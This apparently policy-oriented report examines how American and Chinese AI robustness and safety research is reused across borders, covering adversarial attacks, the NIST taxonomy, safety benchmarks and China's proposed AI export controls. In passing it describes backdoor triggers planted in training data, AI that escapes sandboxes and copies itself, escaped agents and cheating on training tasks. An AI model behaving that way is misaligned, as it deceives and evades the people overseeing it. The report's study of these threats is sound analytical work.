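Before the 2023 paper, the best score without extra real photographs was 66.11 per cent. It then rose by 7.6 points in total, about 60 per cent of which came from Wang and colleagues.

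The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues probably saved Livermore months of work rather than years. Wang and colleagues changed little in DeepMind's training method except the images, and they write that the question of trying a better image generator "naturally arises". Another group would probably have tried one soon, and Livermore itself tested two newer generators.

Livermore also learned the limits of the recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling it up to human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. A military laboratory that knows this can fund other methods instead.

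### A Tsinghua attack in IBM's toolbox

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018 as a free library under a permissive licence. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, later supported its development through the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the library. A tester puts a model in a standard wrapper that accepts models written in TensorFlow, PyTorch and several other frameworks. She picks an attack, limits how much it can alter the inputs, and gets back the altered inputs. She can also combine defences, such as adversarial training and a detector that flags suspicious inputs while the model runs. Any user can run the attacks that contributors have added to the library.

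Later releases of the library appear to include the momentum attack that a Tsinghua team published in 2017. If so, somebody thought the attack worth implementing, although it took little work because momentum only adds a running total to an attack the library already had. This does not show that anyone at the Defense Department has run the code.

People who use a library rarely see where its parts come from. An engineer who runs the momentum attack through the toolbox will probably credit IBM in her report, if she credits anyone, so searching American test reports for the names of Chinese universities would miss her use of the attack.

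Chinese groups also publish toolkits. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) cites IBM's toolbox, Tsinghua's ARES 2.0 and Graph Robustness Benchmark, and Fudan's TextFlint, which tests language software. The researchers checked the Graph Robustness Benchmark in January 2026 and found version 0.1.0, dated 2021, so its makers may have stopped developing it. An attack written for an abandoned toolkit is more likely to stay in use if someone copies it into a maintained library.

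### Chinese papers in NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out an official American vocabulary for attacks on AI and defences against them. NIST published it in March, and NIST's record page lists a corrected version dated 1 April. The guidance is voluntary, but NIST intends it to inform later standards, and contractors who want customers to understand their test reports have good reason to use its terms.

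References 53 to 271 in its alphabetical list run from Carlini to Nguyen. About seven of these 219 works, or 3 per cent, appear to have first authors who were then at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, but this count is approximate because the list doesn't include affiliations. The share in the whole list is probably higher, because common Chinese surnames such as Wang, Zhang and Zhou come later in the alphabet. Most of the seven seem to have co-authors outside China, so they are hard to assign to one country.

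All seven papers describe attacks. Four concern backdoors, in which an attacker plants examples containing a secret trigger in the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. These attacks hide the trigger in text or in an image's pixels, or disguise it as a natural reflection.

In one of the taxonomy's opening examples, Vassilev and colleagues warn that altered images have made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. Their sources include another of the seven, a 2021 study of lane detection by Jing, Tang and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese company Tencent.

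The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues omits the Tsinghua momentum attack, even though it has a subsection on attacks that transfer between models. It also seems to omit the Chinese safety datasets BeaverTails and SALAD-Bench, while it includes the Western test sets HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on the subject since 2021 and don't claim to survey them all, so the absence of any one paper means little.

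In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name three defences that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. They credit these methods to researchers who worked in the United States and Europe. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which allows a proof that small changes cannot alter the result. Formal verification checks a network's behaviour mathematically.

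Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that looked good under weak tests and then failed under stronger ones. The Tsinghua denoiser and many American proposals failed in this way, so such failures don't mean that Chinese defences are unusually weak.

### Peking University's labels and an American filter

Han, Rao and colleagues (2024), of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, built *WildGuard*, an open filter that judges whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. They compared it with ten other open filters on ten public benchmarks and their own new test set. They report that it did about as well as GPT-4, or better, on all three tasks.

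BeaverTails, which Peking University released in 2023, about a year before *WildGuard*, appears to be one of the ten benchmarks Han and colleagues used to test their filter. Testers run the benchmark's labelled answers through the filter and count how often it agrees with the human annotators. Han and colleagues trained the filter on data they had assembled themselves, so BeaverTails affected its evaluation more than its training.

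If a developer averages ten benchmark scores equally, a filter that gains five points on one benchmark gains only half a point overall. But the labels also reflect a judgement about what counts as harmful. An annotator in Beijing may mark an explanation of how to open a locked car as harmful, while an annotator in Seattle would allow it. A filter that agrees with the Beijing annotator then scores higher on that benchmark, and developers who choose filters by their average scores adopt a little of that annotator's judgement.

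The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues cites *WildGuard*. Chinese work can therefore contribute to the taxonomy's sources without being cited in it.

### American tests and methods in Chinese work

Chinese reuse of American work is easier to document because Chinese authors name what they borrow and often build directly on it. The Tsinghua momentum attack, for example, builds on an attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that alters a picture in one step. Kurakin and colleagues at Google extended that attack to many small steps, and the Tsinghua team then added the running total. IBM's toolbox may therefore contain an American idea that Chinese researchers improved.

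Chinese test sets use American companies' models as tools and also borrow from their safety work. ChatGPT generated nearly a third of SafetyBench's questions, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 generated some of SALAD-Bench's. These models were only tools, as Qwen was in the studies of emergent misalignment. SALAD-Bench also took its categories of harm partly from lists by OpenAI and Meta, so American safety work shaped what it tests for.

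Chinese evaluators also run American benchmarks unchanged. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses its results on Stanford's CyBench to help decide which zone of its risk framework a model falls in, and therefore which safeguards the model needs. Concordia AI uses CyBench and Meta's CyberSecEval in its risk indices.

DeepSeek's use of CyberGym, a benchmark from Berkeley, is weaker evidence of interest in safety. The company reported V4.1-Flash's score mainly to show the model's skill. Buyers want to compare it with OpenAI's models, which they can do only if both companies run the same test. Chinese companies would have this commercial reason to use American benchmarks even if they had no concern about dangerous capabilities.

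Groups that use the same benchmark also share its faults. Livermore's team checked the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that its best model misclassified after an attack, and judged that 727 no longer matched their labels. Excluding these raised the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. Chinese groups that report CIFAR-10 scores face the same problem and could use Livermore's work to correct for it.

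### Two syntheses with authors from both sides

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on advanced AI for governments. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for safety research. Each combines Chinese and Western work, and goes beyond de facto sharing because its contributors agreed to write it together.

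Because of home bias, foreign authors often overlook good Chinese papers. Documents with both Chinese and foreign contributors are useful because a Chinese contributor can show colleagues a paper they would not have found. The colleagues' decision to keep the citation is better evidence of the paper's standing than a citation from the university where it was written.

The International AI Safety Report is poor evidence that Americans reuse Chinese methods and datasets. Officials in Washington or Beijing can act on its findings without opening the original papers, so they may not know when they are relying on an experiment from the other country. A test engineer has to open the original paper because she needs the code and data, which a summary for governments doesn't contain.

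### What is known about the American military

The public evidence does not show reuse in a weapon or sensor in service. DARPA supported the toolbox. Livermore belongs to the Department of Energy, which also funded the robustness study. That study used small photographs of animals and vehicles. Vassilev and colleagues count infrared, radar and lidar pictures as image data, so their categories suit military sensors, but NIST is a civilian agency.

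Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten military test programmes use a Chinese method and each has a 2 per cent chance of naming it in a public document. There is then about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of them names it. A reader who first thought use and non-use equally likely, and then found no mention, should lower her estimate of use only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

Secrecy is one reason the chance is so low. Test reports list a system's weaknesses, so the services have good reason to classify them. A contractor may also prefer not to explain to a customer why her test plan cites a university in Beijing. If the method reached her through IBM's toolbox, she may not know that it is Chinese. Even a full list of the software in her test system would include the toolbox but not the Tsinghua paper.

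The absence of Chinese methods from public documents is not good evidence that American testers secretly use them, either. These testers have strong attacks of their own and can use AutoAttack, the standard attack suite developed in Europe, without reading a Chinese paper. Some may have looked at Chinese methods and found them unsuited to radar or infrared. Public documents are equally unreliable for judging whether the Chinese military uses American safety tools.

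A published test plan that listed its attacks would be better evidence because it would show whether they included the momentum method. A set of military test images altered with a named Chinese method would also be better evidence. A citation in a defence laboratory's paper would be weaker, since researchers cite many methods they never run.

### Attacks, defences, datasets and frameworks

The cases differ more by what was reused than by country. The table leaves out models and text that researchers used only as tools.

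| Kind | Chinese or Chinese-led work in American use | Western work in Chinese use |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Momentum attack, apparently in IBM's toolbox; about seven papers in part of NIST's reference list | Google's one-step and many-step attacks, which the momentum attack extends |
| Defence | The 2023 training recipe, which Livermore copied and improved | Adversarial training and DeepMind's version of it, which the 2023 recipe uses |
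| Dataset | BeaverTails, apparently in *WildGuard*'s tests | CyBench, CyberSecEval and CyberGym |
| Framework | No equally clear case | Lists of harms from OpenAI and Meta; company safety commitments |

Attacks are the easiest methods to reuse across borders because the user doesn't have to trust the author. An engineer can run a Tsinghua attack on her own model and learn in an afternoon whether it works.

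Reusing a defence takes more trust than reusing an attack, because a test that fails to break the defence may have been too weak. Livermore could rely on the Wuhan recipe because the 2023 team had released its code and reported results under AutoAttack. Standard tests of this kind make it much easier for researchers in China and the United States to reuse each other's defences.

Datasets are easy to reuse, but reuse between the two countries is uneven. Chinese evaluators use American benchmarks of dangerous skills to decide how risky a model is. Americans seem to have used BeaverTails, a Chinese dataset that measures ordinary harmful answers, as one test among many. A closer match for Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of CyBench would be an American agency basing a decision about a model on a Chinese test of dangerous capabilities.

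Frameworks have moved mostly towards China. For example, a Chinese industry alliance wrote its own version of Western companies' safety commitments. Chinese frameworks mix safety with political control of content, so American companies would have to separate the two before borrowing anything. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines would be among the easier parts to borrow, since they set thresholds for dangerous abilities that concern both governments.

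## Laws and institutions that widen or narrow the exchange

The Tsinghua attack and the Wuhan training recipe reached American engineers because their authors could post them freely online. Export controls may change that for some Chinese AI work. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on 23 AI technologies.

### What Announcement 48 would control

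China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48, would add 40 entries, 23 on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI entries on the prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list.

The catalogue has existed since 2001. According to ChinaTalk, China has recently used it to list technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give it leverage over other countries because it dominates their production. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

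The ministry gives safety as its reason for the new AI entries. A spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* warned that tools for generating malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the wrong hands. Global Times is a state newspaper, but American officials share this concern.

The table lists the draft's entries closest to safety work, based on the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

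| Technology | Proposed status | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and evades detection | Prohibited | Can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Deepfake checks for data crossing China's borders | Prohibited | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| Models trained on "core data" and offered as services | Prohibited | None listed |
| High-performance agents | Prohibited | Used in highly sensitive settings, such as defence |
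| Other deepfake detection | Restricted | At least 98% accuracy and recall |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | Restricted | Meets set benchmarks |
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank |
| Agent planning, tool use and teamwork | Restricted | Meets set thresholds |

Akin's summary does not include adversarial examples, jailbreak prompts or safety question sets, so a new version of the momentum attack or of SALAD-Bench would probably need no licence. Most of the Chinese work that Americans have reused is of this kind. The draft matters more for tools that attack computers, tools that detect fakes, and the largest models.

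### Attack tools and deepfake detectors

According to Colville, the prohibited cyber entry covers AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments) and copying itself. Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models for several of these abilities. Question sets and simulated networks for measuring these abilities are not weapons, but an automated attacker that breaks into a simulated network might be one if it is good enough to threaten a real network.

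American testers would lose something if Chinese groups stopped sharing such attack programs. But the programs would also help criminals, and an American laboratory might well keep them private too.

The deepfake entries are harder to explain as safety measures, since a detector protects people from deception. Recall is the share of fakes that a detector catches, and accuracy is the share of all clips that it labels correctly. Suppose a detector with 95 per cent recall and 95 per cent accuracy examines 1,000 video clips, of which 100 are fake. It catches 95 of the fakes, misses five, and labels 45 genuine clips as fake, making 50 mistakes in total.

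A company could not export a detector with these scores if it built the detector to manage the risks of data leaving China. It could export an equally good detector built for a newspaper, and would need no licence until the scores reached 98 per cent. An American intelligence analyst who checks battlefield footage could therefore obtain a fairly good Chinese detector more easily than an excellent one.

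Keeping a detector's parameters private slows down a forger looking for changes that make a fake pass as genuine. But it also prevents anyone abroad from checking a Chinese detector the way outsiders checked the Tsinghua denoiser.

### When a large model needs a licence

The controls would cover a large model's core technology if the model passed any one of three thresholds. "Core technology" includes the weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and methods for making training and use more efficient.

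The first threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations during training. The Biden administration used the same number in a 2023 executive order, and California uses it in its AI safety law. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as much.

Four Chinese models had already passed the second threshold, 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. A model can pass it while staying far below the first because of a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb for training is

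operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active at a time, would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a fifth of the first threshold. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and often use this design, so the second threshold is stricter for them. That threshold will soon matter more, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

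The third threshold is a place in the global top ten at the time of export. The draft refers to rankings by leading testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, usage volume, training efficiency or safety.

The inclusion of safety could make a developer's more useful methods harder to export. Suppose a Chinese model ranks fourteenth in the world for resisting jailbreaks and falls below both other thresholds. Its developer may export the training method freely. If the developer improves the safeguards until the model ranks ninth, the method needs a licence, even though American laboratories would learn more from it. The effect may be small if licences are quick, but a developer that wanted to avoid the paperwork would have one more reason not to publish safety scores, which few Chinese companies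 do now.

A model of any size would also need a licence to leave China if it was trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that the important data does not greatly improve research in its field and the model does not reproduce it. It also exempts important data that anyone can legally obtain. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the rule may apply to a model even if the original data never leaves China.

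This could affect work of military interest. A large model that reads satellite images may depend on data that a Chinese ministry considers important. An American testing similar software would want to know how that model fails, and could still read a paper about the failures but might not get the model itself.

### Published work and first publication

MOFCOM's proposed controls exclude AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. Akin reads this exclusion as covering both prohibited and restricted entries. Americans can therefore keep using every Chinese paper, dataset and model that is now public, and the proposal gives Beijing no new power to withdraw them.

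The exemption applies less clearly to a technology being published for the first time, because the technology is private until then and posting it to a public website makes it available abroad. For restricted technologies, the ministry's answer is an automatic licence that would cover open-sourcing and some other activities, such as joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. The spokesperson said these exports could go ahead once registered.

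Akin describes automatic licences only for restricted technologies, so a group with an unpublished tool on the prohibited list would have no obvious legal way to release it. The rules also leave a smaller gap for academic papers. The ministry lists open-sourcing among the activities that qualify for an automatic licence, but not the first publication of a paper. A paper that describes a restricted training method in enough detail to copy it might need a licence, or officials might treat it as public as soon as it appears.

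American law addresses the submission of unpublished papers more directly. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American export rules for civilian and dual-use technology, generally don't control published information or manuscripts sent to journals for possible publication. An American robustness researcher can submit a paper to a foreign journal without wondering whether doing so counts as an export. A Chinese researcher with a similar paper would have to rely on officials to interpret the new Chinese rule generously.

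How long the automatic licence would take is also unknown. Colville notes that China has no established automatic licensing procedure for technology. It has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. A two-week wait would be only a nuisance for most safety research, since a benchmark that saves an American group seven months of work would still save it six and a half. The wait would matter more for fixing a flaw that attackers are already using.

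Colville expects open-sourcing to continue because it is part of the leadership's AI strategy, and he thinks the aim is more to monitor releases than to obstruct them. But he worries that the mechanism would let the ministries delay, block or redirect releases later. China used licensing this way in 2025, when it severely disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing export licences slowly.

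MOFCOM would leave some access to restricted models uncontrolled. Foreigners could keep using them through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), and could run lightweight versions on their own devices. Installing a full restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign servers could get an automatic licence.

An American would need only a programming interface to test jailbreaks on a restricted model, but research on activations, such as the work on persona vectors, requires the weights. If a company offered its next model only as a service, outside researchers could still test jailbreaks on it but could not study its activations.

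### Registration since October

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies before it happens, including exports already under way. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology in China for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases.

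The ownership rule follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed because of a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk thinks such a sale would count as an export under the new rule. An American company buying a Chinese start-up for its safety team would face the same obstacle.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration, unlike licensing, is meant to tell the ministry what is leaving the country. Exporters decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The form's fields for the recipient, end use and level of secrecy suit a sale to one customer, but a laboratory that posts weights for anyone to download has no single recipient to enter. The form also has a field for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be meant for open-source releases.

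Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that helps models answer faster and more cheaply. Colville argues that DeepInfer could fall under the controls even though it is not a model, because the draft includes methods for speeding up a model's answers. DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. If that ranking counts as a global top-ten place, the software would need a licence.

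On 22 October a social media account of China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The whole process therefore took six days at most. State media had good reason to report a smooth start, and both companies are prominent enough to get quick attention, so a university group with one graduate student handling the form may take longer.

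Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed that the consultation had ended and defended the proposal without announcing any changes. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty remained unsettled. On 1 December, the South Korean law firm Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still expected the ministries to decide the final scope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also treats the list as a proposal.

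The delay may briefly increase what is available to Americans. Technology that is public before the catalogue takes effect stays outside it, so companies have a reason to release large models early. A rise in Chinese releases in late 2026 may therefore reflect this incentive rather than growing openness.

### Rules on software flaws

Another set of Chinese rules already limits what safety researchers can tell foreigners. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. People who find flaws generally may not publish the details before the product's maker has a fix ready. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

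A researcher in China who finds a flaw in an American program for running language models may tell the company that makes it, but may not tell CAISI, the American government's testing centre, until the flaw is public. This rule leaves the most useful line of communication open, because the company can repair its product. But it prevents early warning to everyone else who uses the program, including military contractors.

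Researchers at CAICT and two universities published the OpenClaw flaw and its fix together, as the rules favour. Western security analysts worry that the Chinese government learns of flaws before most users can protect themselves and could use them for spying.

Chinese officials wrote the 2021 rules for flaws in ordinary hardware and software. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw, and Chinese groups publish jailbreaks regularly. An AI system that finds software flaws could soon fall under both Announcement 48, which would restrict its export, and the 2021 rules, which cover the flaws it finds.

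### American limits on Chinese models

American restrictions mostly concern the government's use of Chinese products. The Navy and NASA told their staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, and bars contractors from using such AI in their Pentagon work. It allows exceptions, including for research.

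Those exceptions matter for assurance. A weapons tester may need to run DeepSeek's model precisely because the Chinese military appears to use it, and a ban without exceptions would prevent that.

None of this stops a contractor from reading a Chinese paper. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash describes how to inspect training tasks for ways to cheat, and an American engineer can build the same inspection with American models. The momentum attack contains no Chinese model, so she can also run it on a Pentagon system. AgentDoG, the Shanghai laboratory's monitor for agents, is a harder case because some versions are derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. The act does not name Shanghai AI Laboratory or Alibaba, but a cautious contracting officer might refuse any Chinese monitor, and the refusal would not appear in any public record.

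Washington also imposed controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but has since lifted the controls. Limits on foreign access to American models affect the flow of knowledge to China and some of the flow back. If Shanghai AI Laboratory and Alibaba lost access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, their published comparisons of American and Chinese models would end at once, because they cannot keep copies of closed models.

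### The dispute over NeurIPS

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published a clause that applied American sanctions to participation. Chinese researchers and scientific bodies responded with a boycott, and the organisers reversed the clause, but China's national science association kept its halt on funding.

The reversal lets Chinese researchers take part again, but the halt still makes it harder for some of them to pay for it. Their papers will usually appear online anyway, so the loss is in personal contact. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, deep American networks helped some Chinese chemists win American citations. If the same is true in AI, fewer conversations at conferences will lead Americans to overlook more good Chinese papers.

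A lasting shift to conferences inside China would have a larger effect. NeurIPS reviews Chinese and American papers by the same process and publishes them together in English, but a domestic Chinese conference may not do either, and its papers could be missing from the indexes that Americans search. But the science association's decision affects only the money it controls, and universities and companies can still pay for their own staff.

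### The American-Chinese dialogue on AI

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI regularly. They will exchange views on its risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

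A commitment to exchange views is weak, and neither quoted passage mentions papers, test data or models. The incident channel could provide information that open publication does not. Chinese companies need to report serious incidents only to officials, so those officials may know about an escaped agent that no American has heard of. They could now warn Washington directly, but it is unclear whether they would if the agent belonged to a leading Chinese company.

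In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is the closest either government has come to promising an exchange of safety methods, though Bessent gave no details of what each side would share.

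Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says more generally that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and it does not mention weapons. Neither report describes any agreement to share test results or methods.

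Even a firm rule about human control would need tests behind it, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds is formally in control, just like one who spends an hour checking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Researchers in both countries could write such scenarios without secret data, run them on public models, as CSIS did with DeepSeek, and publish the results now, while officials decide what their own exchange will contain.
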